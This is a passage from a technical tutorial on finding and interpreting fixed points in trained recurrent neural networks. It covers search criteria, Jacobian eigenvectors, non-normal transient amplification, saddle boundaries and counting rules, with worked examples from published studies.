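| Network | Value of q | Speed | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | 10⁻³⁰ (optimiser's tolerance) | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ in 30 time units |
| Running average, points for the linear approximation | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000014 | 0.0004 in 30 time units |
| Running average, starts of long test runs | up to 10⁻⁷ | 0.00045 | 0.013 in 30 time units |
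| Running average, map of the plane | up to 10⁻⁴ | 0.014 | 0.42 in 30 time units |
| Sentiment | below 10⁻⁸, averaged over units | 0.0001 per unit and word | 0.0175 per unit in 175 words |
| Cue timing | below 10⁻⁶ | 0.0014 per step | 0.07 in a 50-step cue |
| Working memory, first delay | 1.54 × 10⁻⁶ on average | 0.0018 per step | 0.18 in 100 steps |
| Working memory, second delay | 1.33 × 10⁻⁶ on average | 0.0016 per step | 0.16 in 100 steps |

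The running-average network shows why the conversion is useful. Pulses arrive up to 30 seconds apart, and the network's mean squared error is about 10⁻⁷, so its output is typically off by about 0.0003. A drift of 0.42 would ruin this accuracy unless it was in a direction that doesn't affect the output. The points near the 10⁻⁴ cutoff help show the shape of the plane, but the network probably doesn't hold its memories at points where its state drifts so fast.

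The sentiment figures are per unit because of the averaging. In a network of 256 units, for example, a drift of 0.0175 in each unit moves the whole state by 0.28. The reviews averaged about 175 words, so a point that barely passes the cutoff could move noticeably during a review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report similar results with other cutoffs, so the curve they found probably doesn't depend on this one.

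The size of a time step also affects q. The networks in both 2025 studies move only a fifth of the way towards their new target activity at each step, so the change per step is a fifth of the continuous-time velocity and q is 25 times smaller. A cutoff of 10⁻⁶ per step in these networks is equivalent to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ in Sussillo and Barak's.

Abulikemu and colleagues started from 1,000 states in each delay and kept the 100 slowest results for their stability analysis, instead of setting a cutoff on q. This guarantees enough points from every network, but the effective cutoff varies between networks. They wanted to know whether networks modelled on brains with a wider range of connectivity patterns had more stable memories, and found that these networks had smaller leading eigenvalues. The same networks also had lower cutoffs, so the comparison partly confounds the stability of the points with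 their speed. Repeating it with one cutoff for all networks would show whether the differing cutoffs affected the result.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used a criterion closer to the purpose of the search. They wanted every point that satisfies the first inequality of the previous section by a wide margin, including points that are not minima of q.

The drift formula assumes a constant speed, but the modes at the point can change the result a great deal. If the initial velocity v lies along a mode with rate λ, the state moves

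$$\frac{v\,(e^{\lambda T}-1)}{\lambda}$$

in time T. For q = 10⁻⁴ and T = 30, the estimate of 0.42 falls to 0.13 if λ = −0.1 and rises to 2.7 if λ = 0.1.

The most reliable way to judge whether a possible memory state is slow enough is to run the network from it, with the input held constant, for as long as the task requires. It is slow enough if the state moves much less than the distance between two memories the network has to tell apart. This test doesn't work for saddles, because rounding errors grow and push the state away from even an exact saddle. For a saddle, the analyst can instead estimate the distance to the true fixed point, √(2q)/|λ|, and check that the linear approximation holds that far.

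### Other ways to find fixed points

Minimising q from sampled states doesn't guarantee a complete list, however many searches the analyst runs. Several other methods offer stronger guarantees, though only under certain conditions.

Newton's method solves F(h) = 0 using the same step −J⁻¹F as above. If it starts close enough to a fixed point with an invertible Jacobian, the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. From further away, a step can land almost anywhere. In the single-unit network with I = 0, for example, the velocity curve is nearly flat at 0.85. A search started there jumps to −11, then to −2, and ends at the attractor at −1.92, even though the fixed point at 0 is the nearest to the start. Lines of slow points cause similar jumps because J is nearly singular along them. Newton's method can't find ghosts, since F is not zero there. It is most useful for refining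 candidates from a search on q.

Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, aim at a global solution. A directional fiber is the set of states where the velocity points along one chosen direction c, forwards or backwards:

$$F(h) = \alpha c.$$

The fiber contains every state whose update equals αc for some number α. A state is a fixed point when α is zero, so every fixed point lies on the fiber, whichever direction c we choose. The condition gives N equations for N + 1 unknowns (the N coordinates of the state, and α), and for almost any c the solutions form smooth curves that a program can follow step by step.

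In the two-variable system, when c = (1, 0), the fiber is the straight line h₂ = h₁/2. It passes through all three fixed points, so a program that follows it will find them all. When c = (−0.1, 1), the fiber consists of three separate curves with one fixed point on each, so a program that follows only one curve will miss the other two points. The whole fiber is guaranteed to contain every fixed point, but a program may not reach all of its pieces from one starting point.

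We can search exactly for fixed points in networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Once we choose which units are active, the network is linear, and we can solve for its fixed point directly. We then check that the solution has those same units active. For example, a single unit might have the update h(t+1) = max(0, 2h(t) − 1). If it is active, h = 2h − 1, so h = 1, which makes 2h − 1 positive, as required. If it is inactive, h = 0, which makes 2h − 1 negative, as required. These are the only two cases, so the fixed points are exactly 0 and 1.

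Trying every combination this way finds all the fixed points, except where the linear equations have no unique solution, but N units have 2ᴺ combinations. Abulikemu and colleagues used rectified linear units, so the exact method applies to their networks in principle. However, their connections follow a map of 360 brain regions, and 360 units have about 10¹⁰⁸ combinations, which is too many to try. Eisenmann and colleagues (2023) developed a search for piecewise-linear networks that avoids trying them all. It solves for the fixed point of one combination, switches to the combination of units active at that solution, and repeats. Every fixed point it accepts is exact, but a limited number of searches can still miss some.

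### Missed and spurious points

The search results indicate roughly how many points are missing. Suppose 600 searches find 26 points, three of which turn up only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule for unseen cases, the chance that the next search finds a new point is about 3 in 600. The estimate applies only to searches that begin from the same kind of starting state. If none of the starting states came from a transition between memories, the estimate could be very low even though the searches had missed every saddle.

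Running the network forward is a good check on the search. If the network comes to rest at a point the search didn't find, the search has missed an attractor. If it never comes to rest, it may have a cycle, which a search on q can't find because the state keeps moving all the way round. Bowler and colleagues ran their networks for twice the length of a trial to confirm the fixed points and identify cycles. The analyst can also start slightly to either side of each saddle and check that both runs end at a known fixed point or cycle.

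Two neighbouring attractors with no saddle on the list are another sign that the search may have missed a point. The search for the missing saddle can start from two states, one leading to each attractor. Running the network from the state halfway between them shows which half of the interval still has ends leading to different attractors, and repeating the test on that half closes in on the boundary. The runs that start closest to the boundary usually slow down near a saddle, and their slowest states are good starting points for a new search. For isolated fixed points, an index test, which counts points by the sign of a determinant, can sometimes prove that one is missing.

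The analyst can check for spurious points by continuing each search with a stricter tolerance. At a true fixed point, the position settles and q falls to the limit set by rounding. At a ghost, the position also settles, but q levels off above that limit. On a line of slow points, q may fall very slowly while the position slides along the line.

The single-unit network has a ghost when I = 0.54. The network's lowest speed on the negative side is 0.0072, at h = −0.88, which gives q = 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. A cutoff of 10⁻⁴ would accept this as a fixed point, but further iterations would not reduce q. The state takes about 44 units of time to pass the ghost, so the network could use it as a memory in a task that lasts 10 units but would lose the memory in one that lasts 100.

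Even with a good list of fixed points, it can be hard to decide which one to linearise around at a given moment. Smith and colleagues address this by training a second network to supply the points. The nearest point is a common choice. Sussillo and Barak, for example, replaced the running-average network with a series of linear systems, switching to the closest of their 2,000 slow points at every time step. They compared the result with the full network for one pulse at a time. Although the slow points were all over the plane, the linear systems stored the new value much more accurately (mean squared error 0.0067) than they moved the previous value into the older position (0.074). The second error corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.27, when the pulses range from −1 to 1.

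## Reading the Jacobian at a point

The recurrent Jacobian combines the connections, which are the same at every state, with the slopes of the units, which are not. As the first section noted, its entries for Sussillo and Barak's continuous-time network are

$$J_{ij} = -\delta_{ij} + W_{ij}\tanh'(h_j).$$

Column j of W contains the weights from unit j to the other units, and the slope tanh′(hⱼ) multiplies the whole column. The slope is 1 at hⱼ = 0, 0.42 at hⱼ = 1 and 0.07 at hⱼ = 2. A small change in hⱼ is therefore passed on at full strength when hⱼ is near zero and has almost no effect on the other units when unit j is saturated.

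### One set of weights, several local dynamics

Take two units that inhibit each other with weights of −2. At the origin both slopes are 1, and the Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1) and −3 along (1, 1). The origin is a saddle: if one unit gets slightly ahead, it suppresses the other and the difference grows. The same network has fixed points at (1.92, −1.92) and (−1.92, 1.92), where the slopes are only 0.083. The off-diagonal entries shrink to −0.17, the eigenvalues become −0.83 and −1.17, and both points are attractors.

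A constant input does not appear in the formula for J, but it can have a similar effect by moving the fixed point. An input of 3 to both units moves the symmetric fixed point from the origin to (1.28, 1.28). The slopes there are 0.26, so the eigenvalue along (1, −1) drops from 1 to −0.47 and small differences between the units now decay.

Some papers describe the state by the units' outputs instead of their activations. The slopes then multiply the rows of W instead of the columns, which changes the eigenvectors but not the eigenvalues. If v is a right eigenvector for the activations, the corresponding one for the outputs is v with each entry multiplied by that unit's slope, so the entries for saturated units are close to zero.

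Units with zero slope also affect the spectrum. The memory network in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) has many such units. Each one sets a column of the discrete-time Jacobian to zero, which contributes to a large peak of eigenvalues at 0. In the continuous-time network above, the same units would give eigenvalues of −1, which come only from each unit's own decay. A peak at either value mostly indicates how many units are inactive or saturated.

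### Stability, time constants and frequencies

The stability rules in the first section hold because a mode evolves as e^(λt) in continuous time and as λᵗ in discrete time. The same expressions give the time constant, the time in which a mode grows or shrinks by a factor e. In continuous time it is 1/|Re λ|. In discrete time, Maheswaranathan and colleagues take the modulus (magnitude) of the eigenvalue and set |λ|ᵗ equal to e^(−t/τ), which gives

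$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|.$$

An eigenvalue of 0.99 has a time constant of 99.5 steps, and one of 0.999 has a time constant of 999.5. After 100 steps the first mode retains 37 per cent of its size and the second 90 per cent. A small error in an eigenvalue near 1 therefore changes the time constant a great deal, so it's better to report the time constant next to the length of the task than the eigenvalue alone.

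A complex pair of eigenvalues also gives the frequency of rotation. In continuous time, the frequency is the imaginary part, in radians per unit of time. In discrete time, it is the eigenvalue's angle θ, in radians per step, and a full turn takes 2π/θ steps. For example, the pair 0.9 ± 0.2i has modulus 0.92 and angle 0.219. The resulting oscillation takes 28.7 steps per turn but has a time constant of 12.3 steps, so it completes less than half a turn before shrinking by a factor of e. A negative real eigenvalue has angle π and a period of two steps. In Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave generator, the imaginary part of the unstable pair closely matched the target frequency at all 51 fixed points.

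Simulating a continuous-time network in discrete steps changes its eigenvalues. With steps of 0.2 time units, an eigenvalue λ becomes 1 + 0.2λ. A pure rotation with λ = ±i neither grows nor decays in continuous time, but its eigenvalues in the simulation are 1 ± 0.2i. Their modulus is about 1.02, so the rotation grows by a factor of e about every 51 steps. The safest choice is the Jacobian of the update that the network ran during training.

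### The effect of an input k steps later

Suppose the network is at a fixed point, receives one input that differs from the constant value by x, and then goes back to the constant input. In the linear approximation the input displaces the state by J^inp x, and each later step multiplies the displacement by J^rec. After k steps it is

$$(J^{\mathrm{rec}})^k J^{\mathrm{inp}}x.$$

To see which part survives, put the right eigenvectors of J^rec in the columns of a matrix R, the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ, and the left eigenvectors in the rows of L = R⁻¹. Then J^rec = RΛL. In the product RΛLRΛL the inner L and R cancel, so the square is RΛ²L, and the k-th power is RΛᵏL. Written out mode by mode, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues do, the displacement after k steps is

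$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,\left(\ell_a^{\top}J^{\mathrm{inp}}x\right).$$

The bracket is a single number, the amount of the input that enters mode a. The factor λᵏ is the share that remains after k steps, and the right eigenvector r is the direction in which it appears in the state. The left eigenvector ℓ determines which inputs enter the mode, so some papers call it the selection vector. If a context signal changes ℓ, the network can switch to storing a different input along the same direction.

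If the output is a weighted sum of the state with weights c, each mode contributes λᵏ(c·r)(ℓᵀJ^inp x) to the output. A mode therefore affects the output only if the input excites it, it lasts long enough, and c·r is not zero.

Because L is the inverse of R, the product of ℓₐ and rₐ is 1, and ℓₐ is orthogonal to every other right eigenvector. Some software instead scales left eigenvectors to length 1, which gives wrong amounts unless the analyst rescales them. The formula also needs a full set of eigenvectors. The attractor at (1, 1/2) in the first section's two-variable system has only one, so the analyst has to use the matrix itself.

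### A worked example

Consider a discrete-time network with two units and

$$J^{\mathrm{rec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.49 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Unit 1 keeps its activity from one step to the next. Unit 2 loses half of its activity at each step and feeds into unit 1. For simplicity, we assume the input adds directly to the two units, so J^inp is the identity matrix.

| | Slow mode | Fast mode |
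|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Time constant | 99.5 steps | 1.44 steps |
| Right eigenvector | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Left eigenvector | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The slow mode shows up only in unit 1, but its left eigenvector gives both units equal weight. The next table follows four inputs.

| Input | Amount entering the slow mode | State after 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
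| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.99, 0) | (0.904, 0) | (0.366, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0.49, 0.5) | (0.903, 0.001) | (0.366, 0) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.001, −0.001) | (0, 0) |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | (1.05, 0.35) | (1.28, 0.001) | (0.52, 0) |

The input (0, 1) is orthogonal to the slow direction (1, 0), yet it enters the slow mode in full. After ten steps, its effect is almost the same as that of an input sent directly to unit 1. The input (1, −1) has a component along (1, 0), but unit 2 passes on just enough negative activity to cancel it, and the input's effect fades within a few steps.

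The input of length 1 with the largest lasting effect points along the left eigenvector, which here is (0.71, 0.71). It initially moves unit 1 less than the input (1, 0) does, but after one step its effect on unit 1 is larger.

Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, found the same trade-off in much larger networks. They trained 50-unit networks to hold one of six cues and optimised each memory's starting state. With symmetric connections, the best starting state looked like the final memory, and performance dropped when they forced the two to be orthogonal. Networks without the symmetry constraint performed best when the starting state was nearly orthogonal to the final memory, and worse when the two were forced to be similar.

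For linear networks, they proved that the best input for a sufficiently long delay is the one the network amplifies most. In random networks without the symmetry constraint, this input gets closer to orthogonal to the persistent activity as the network grows. They also fitted linear models to recordings of 438 and 625 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys holding a location in memory. The activity first overlapped with the directions that the models amplified most and later with the persistent directions. An analyst who looked for the cue only along the persistent direction would miss it early in the delay.

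### Growth in a stable network

The left and right eigenvectors in the worked example differ because the matrix is non-normal. A real matrix J is normal if JJᵀ = JᵀJ. A normal matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors (complex where the eigenvalues are complex), and each left eigenvector points in the same direction as the corresponding right eigenvector. Symmetric matrices are normal, but the Jacobians of trained networks are rarely normal.

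In a stable non-normal system, activity can grow for a while even though every mode decays. *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* analyses this in a pair consisting of one excitatory and one inhibitory unit. If the excitatory unit acts on both with weight 5 and the inhibitory unit with weight −6, the continuous-time Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -6 \\ 5 & -7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

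Its eigenvalues are −1, with right eigenvector (6, 5), and −2, with right eigenvector (1, 1). Now raise the excitatory unit by 1 and lower the inhibitory unit by 1. This displacement is

$$(1, -1) = 2\,(6, 5) - 11\,(1, 1),$$

the difference of two components that are each about 11 times as long as the displacement itself. At first they almost cancel. The second component decays twice as fast, so the cancellation soon fails, and after 0.7 units of time the state is at about (3.25, 2.25), some 2.8 times as far from the fixed point as it started. By t = 5 the distance is down to 7 per cent of the original.

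*Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (2025) uses the angle between right eigenvectors as a simple gauge of this effect. Smaller angles go with stronger transients. The angle is about 5 degrees in the excitatory–inhibitory pair. In the worked example, the two eigenvectors lie along lines 45 degrees apart.

In discrete time, the largest singular value of Jᵏ is the greatest factor by which any displacement can grow in k steps. For a normal matrix, this is the spectral radius (the largest modulus of any eigenvalue) to the power k. In the worked example, the spectral radius is 0.99, but the largest singular value is 1.13 for J and 1.32 for J⁵, and it falls for higher powers. The singular vectors show which displacement grows most and where it ends up. If the largest singular value of J is at most 1, no displacement can grow.

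The corresponding test in continuous time uses the symmetric part of the Jacobian, (J + Jᵀ)/2. Some displacement grows at first if and only if this matrix has a positive eigenvalue. For the excitatory–inhibitory pair, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is 4.02, although both eigenvalues of J are negative.

Bondanelli and Ostojic (2018), in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, applied the test to large networks with random connections of variance g²/N and units that decay at rate 1. Such a network is stable when g < 1 and amplifies some inputs when g > 0.71. It is non-normal at every g, so non-normality alone does not guarantee growth. Between 0.71 and 1, the network is close to instability and therefore slow.

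Eigenvalues can be even more misleading for a chain of units. Suppose each of 100 units passes its activity only to the next, with weight 1.05. A pulse into the first unit travels down the chain for 99 steps, grows to 125 times its original size, and then vanishes. Yet all the eigenvalues are 0, which suggests that the pulse should die out immediately.

*Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) compares networks by how much information a noisy state carries about the input at each earlier step, summed over all steps. The total is 1 for two normal networks, and for chains it grows in proportion to the number of units. If a task has a fixed delay of k steps and the spectrum contains no slow mode, the singular values of Jᵏ are worth checking before concluding that the network has no memory.

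The Schur decomposition shows this hidden chain in any matrix. It rotates the axes until the matrix is triangular, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal (if they are real). For the excitatory–inhibitory pair, the new axes are the sum and the difference of the two activities:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 11 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 11 means that the difference strongly drives the sum, and the 0 means that the sum does not drive the difference. Replacing the 11 with 0 would remove the growth completely without changing either eigenvalue. Christodoulou, Vogels and Agnes (2022), in *Regimes and mechanisms of transient amplification in abstract and biological neural networks*, build networks in triangular form so that they can change the eigenvalues and these one-way connections independently.

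Transient growth also reduces the region in which the linearisation holds. As *Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) points out, a small disturbance can carry the network's state far enough from a stable fixed point to invalidate the linear approximation. For the excitatory–inhibitory pair, the analyst would need to check the approximation at 2.8 times the initial displacement.

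### Decisions in mouse frontal cortex

If a network amplifies activity that is hardly visible in the recordings, the patterns that best predict a decision may not be the ones that drive it. Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues studied this in networks fitted to recordings from 28 mice (*Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, 2025). The mice heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds, and then licked left or right. The recordings covered 7,884 neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a frontal area that the mice need for this task, and 1,932 in the thalamus, a deeper structure connected to that area. The main networks model only the cortical neurons.

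Each unit of the fitted network corresponds to one recorded neuron. The connection matrix has the form

$$W = UAU^{\top},$$

where the columns of U are a few orthogonal patterns of activity and the interaction matrix A describes how they affect each other. In the main model there are ten patterns. Three are coding dimensions, which separate the two tones, the two choices and the two responses. The other seven are residual dimensions, which differ little between left and right trials. The three coding dimensions alone could already explain nearly 90 per cent of the variance, but in that fit they ended up about 80 degrees away from the directions that separate the conditions in the data. Adding residual dimensions largely fixed this.

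The researchers then pushed the fitted networks for 100 milliseconds during the delay. Pushes along the choice dimension mostly faded, except late in the delay. Pushes along some of the residual dimensions flipped the choice, even though each accounts for only 1–4 per cent of the variance. Random pushes of the same size outside the ten dimensions had no effect. Similarly, pushing just the 20–30 neurons most aligned with an influential residual dimension abolished the difference between left and right, but the difference came back after pushes to the most choice-selective neurons.

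They explain this by non-normal interactions between the dimensions. A common measure of non-normality, the Henrici index, is 0 for a normal matrix and at most 1. It averaged 0.78 for A across 40 networks. The eigenvalues of A had both positive and negative real parts, and a Schur decomposition separated the two groups. Patterns in the positive group were active mainly early in the delay, which is also when pushing them flipped the most choices. Pushing patterns in the negative group had the most effect close to the cue to respond. The inputs that A amplified most lay mainly along residual dimensions.

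When the researchers withheld the cue to respond, the network settled into one of two attractors, each corresponding to a choice. They computed the Jacobian −I + DW at these points, where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes. Across 48 networks, the largest real part of its eigenvalues was always negative. A can still have positive eigenvalues, because it leaves out both the decay of the units and their slopes. If every unit had slope g, an eigenvalue a of A would become −1 + ga in the Jacobian. The corresponding mode would grow only if ga was greater than 1, and could switch to decaying as the units saturated and g fell.

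There is good evidence that some residual dimensions control the choice in these models, because the pushes were applied to the full nonlinear networks. The evidence for the mechanism is less direct, because the Henrici index and the Schur decomposition describe A, and a positive eigenvalue of A is not a growth rate. A better test would multiply the linearised updates along the delay-period trajectory and check whether the product has singular values above 1.

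It is also unclear whether the mouse's brain works like the fitted model. The researchers cite an experiment with light-controlled neurons that gave similar results, but they trained the main networks on trial averages, which may not determine how a network responds to perturbations. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, two kinds of linear model fitted averaged recordings from monkeys equally well but differed in how strongly they amplified perturbations.

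### Common misreadings

Several mistakes are easy to make when going from a Jacobian to a claim about computation:

- Judging what a network remembers by the right eigenvector. Plots of slow points encourage this, because a line of slow points runs along the right eigenvector of the slow mode. The line shows where the memory is, but only the left eigenvector shows which inputs get into it.
- Comparing the left eigenvector with the raw input x instead of J^inp x. In the continuous-time network above J^inp is the same everywhere, but in an LSTM it depends on the state, so the same word can enter a mode strongly at one point and weakly at another.
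- Applying the wrong stability rule. An eigenvalue of 0.5 means decay in discrete time and growth in continuous time. For −3 it is the other way round.
- Assuming that the slowest mode is the memory the task needs. It may be a mode that no input enters or that the output weights ignore.
- Treating a network as stable because its Jacobian is stable at every point it visits. Suppose the input makes the network alternate between two points with the Jacobians

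$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have the eigenvalue 0.5 twice, so a displacement would decay if the network stayed at either point. But the product of the two matrices has an eigenvalue of 4.49, so a displacement can more than quadruple every two steps if the network alternates between them.

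## Isolated fixed points: switches and oscillators

After computing the Jacobian at every point, an analyst works out how the points together shape the network's dynamics. This is easiest when the points are isolated, meaning that no other fixed or slow point lies right beside them. Trained networks use isolated points to store separate memories and to sustain oscillations. When they store memories, saddles determine which memory the network settles into.

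### One unit, then three

The self-exciting unit from the section on searching, dh/dt = −h + 2 tanh(h), stores one bit in the sign of h. Its Jacobian, here a single number, is −0.83 at the two attractors (h = ±1.915) and +1 at the repeller (h = 0).

A positive pulse changes the fixed points for as long as it lasts. If its height is above 0.533, the lower attractor and the repeller merge and disappear, and the state moves up towards the remaining attractor. The bit flips only if the state passes 0 before the pulse ends, because the repeller then reappears at 0. A weaker pulse never flips the bit, however long it lasts.

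A pulse just too small to switch the state leaves it close to the repeller, where it moves slowly. The state takes about 5 units of time to fall back to −1 from −0.01, and 9.6 from −0.0001. Each tenfold reduction in the distance from 0 adds another 2.3 units, because displacements near 0 grow as e^t. If a network takes longer and longer to settle as the pulse approaches some critical size, there is probably an unstable fixed point nearby.

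Three copies of the unit that don't affect each other have 27 fixed points in total, because each copy can sit at any of its three. Each copy at 0 adds one unstable direction. The eight attractors are the corners of a cube. The fixed points at the middles of its 12 edges have one unstable direction, those at the centres of its six faces have two, and the one at the centre of the cube has three. To flip one bit, the state travels along an edge and passes the saddle halfway.

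### The three-bit flip-flop

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 randomly connected tanh units to store three bits. Each of its three inputs is zero apart from brief pulses of +1 or −1 at random times. Each of the three outputs has to keep the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. Training changed only the output weights, but the outputs feed back into the network, so training also changed the recurrent dynamics.

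The 600 searches found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones, and the other two had four unstable directions.

| Unstable directions | Three independent units | Found in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 26 |

The totals are nearly the same, but the two lists match only on the attractors. Twelve pairs of memories differ in a single bit, so 16 saddles are more than the task needs. Sussillo and Barak observed that some pairs of attractors have more than one saddle between them, whereas the memory networks that Hopfield and Tank designed in 1986 have no redundant saddles.

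Sussillo and Barak started simulations slightly off each saddle, along its unstable direction, to see where it led. These runs connected the saddles to the memories. Each of the two points with four unstable directions appeared to connect three memories, and Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for these points.

They then tested one of the 24 single-bit transitions, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), by raising the input pulse's height in small steps from 0 to 1. As the height increased, the state came closer to a saddle before returning, until at some height it moved to the new memory instead.

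Part of this result was inevitable. If weak pulses leave the old memory in place and strong ones replace it, a pulse of some intermediate height must put the state exactly on the boundary, and states on a boundary usually flow towards a saddle. But this saddle did not have to be one that the search had already found, so the experiment supports the claim that it sets the threshold for the transition. The state need not visit the saddle in normal operation, because a full-sized pulse can carry it well past the boundary. The experiment did not cover the other 23 transitions, although the runs from the saddles suggest that they work in the same way.

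### Tracing paths and boundaries

The same tracing works for any list of isolated points. The displacement from the unstable point has to be larger than the error in the point's position but small enough for the linear approximation to hold. If the point has only one unstable direction, two runs are enough, one each way along it. If it has more, the analyst has to sample many combinations of them.

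Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) automated this in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They started 100 runs a small distance from each fixed point and built a graph in which the arrow from one point to another was weighted by the share of runs that went from the first to the second. Attractors had arrows only to themselves, and each unstable point had arrows to two or more nearby attractors.

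For the three independent units, a random displacement from the middle of an edge leads to each of two corners half the time. From the centre of a face, it leads to each of four corners a quarter of the time, and from the centre of the cube, to any of the eight. These graphs leave out paths between unstable points. A state pushed from the cube's centre along exactly one unit's axis goes to the centre of a face, but a random push almost never points exactly along an axis. The weights depend on how the analyst chose the displacements, so they aren't the probabilities of transitions during the task, where the input determines which way the state goes.

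The paths show where a state ends up if it starts near a saddle, but a pulse may leave it somewhere else. To predict the outcome then, the analyst needs the whole boundary between the two memories. A saddle with one unstable direction has N − 1 stable ones, so the states that flow into it form a surface that can divide the N-dimensional state space in two. Close to the saddle the surface is nearly flat and consists of the displacements with

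$$\ell^{\top}\Delta h = 0,$$

where ℓ is the left eigenvector of the unstable mode. If the product is positive the state goes to one memory, and if it is negative to the other. The shortest push across the boundary therefore points along the left eigenvector, which is generally different from the direction in which states leave the saddle.

Farther from the saddle the surface bends, and the formula stops working. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, fit a function to the whole boundary instead. They train a second network to assign each state a number ψ that grows at a fixed rate λ along every trajectory:

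$$\psi(h(t)) = \psi(h(0))\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

A state heading for an attractor can satisfy this because ψ becomes infinite there. A state on the boundary never reaches an attractor, so its ψ can't keep growing and has to be zero. For the equation dh/dt = h − h³, with attractors at −1 and 1, the solution for λ = 1 is

$$\psi(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{|1-h^2|}},$$

which is zero only at the unstable point h = 0. Near a saddle with one unstable direction, a smooth ψ with λ equal to the unstable eigenvalue is proportional to ℓᵀΔh, so it extends the linear formula to the rest of state space.

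They tested the method on a 64-unit network that stores one bit. They joined its two attractors with many random curves, ran the network from 100 points on each curve to see where the outcome changed, and found that ψ crossed zero in nearly the same places. In a three-unit network that stores two bits, a push chosen using ψ switched the memory, while a push of the same size aimed straight at the desired attractor failed to switch it.

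A function can satisfy the equation and still be useless, because it may be zero throughout one memory's region or capture only one of several boundaries. Dabholkar and Barak therefore penalise functions whose average is far from zero, and they train several functions on states sampled around known boundary points. They find these points by repeatedly halving the line between two attractors (see the section on searching). An analyst who only wants to know whether one pulse switches a memory can run the network instead.

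### Counting the points

The fixed points of a network with bounded rates obey a counting rule, which can reveal that a search has missed some. In the flip-flop network, the velocity is −h plus feedback from the other units. The feedback is bounded because tanh stays between −1 and 1. Far from the origin, −h therefore outweighs the feedback, and every state moves inward.

Suppose we turn the feedback down gradually to zero. No fixed point can arrive from far away. Points can appear or vanish on the way, but typically in pairs, as in a saddle-node bifurcation, where one member of the pair has an even number of unstable directions and the other an odd number. The number of even points minus the number of odd points therefore stays the same throughout. At the end only dh/dt = −h is left, with a single attractor, so the difference must have been 1 from the start. As a formula,

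$$\sum_{\text{fixed points}} \operatorname{sign}\det(-J) = 1,$$

as long as no Jacobian has an eigenvalue of zero. The determinant is positive if the number of unstable directions is even and negative if it is odd. Three independent units pass the test, because 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1.

The 26 fixed points listed for the flip-flop network fail this test. Ten have an even number of unstable directions (the eight attractors and the two points with four unstable directions) and 16 have an odd number, so the even count minus the odd count is −6 instead of +1. If the 26 points are distinct and correctly classified, the search missed at least seven points with an even number of unstable directions.

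A second check uses symmetry. The flip-flop's equations have no bias terms, and Sussillo and Barak searched with the input off. Since tanh(−h) = −tanh(h), reversing the sign of every unit's activity reverses the velocity. The origin is therefore a fixed point, and every other fixed point h has a counterpart at −h with the same eigenvalues. The total must be odd, but they found 26. In any network with this symmetry, an analyst can add the origin and the negative of every known point to the list without searching.

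Together, the two checks suggest that the missing fixed points could be the origin and three opposite pairs, seven in all. The centres of a cube's faces are natural candidates for the pairs, because they have two unstable directions each in the independent units. The origin would then need an even number of unstable directions, rather than the three it has in the independent units. The 24 transitions that Sussillo and Barak plotted all change a single bit. If their searches started from states on these transitions, few began near the middle of a face, which might explain why they missed these points. Only a new search could confirm this, but the representative flip-flop network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues show does have saddles with one, two and three unstable directions.

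Sherf, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the counting rule in *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks* to show that a large random network with weak enough connections has only one fixed point. Every fixed point in such a network is stable and counts as +1, and the counts must add up to 1.

The rule also holds for some networks of rectified linear units. *Predicting neural network dynamics via graphical analysis* (2018) uses the Poincaré–Hopf theorem to derive it for networks whose units inhibit one another, and *Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks* (2018) concludes from it that a network of n such units can have at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ attractors. The limit for three units is therefore four attractors, compared with the eight that three tanh units can have.

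The rule can fail when activity is unbounded. The rectified unit from the section on searching, h(t+1) = max(0, 2h(t) − 1), has a stable fixed point at 0 and an unstable one at 1, so the difference is 0 even though no fixed point is missing. In discrete time, only real eigenvalues above 1 count, because the matrix in the formula becomes I − J. An eigenvalue of −1.5 makes a point unstable but doesn't change the sign of the determinant.

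### Whether the missing points matter

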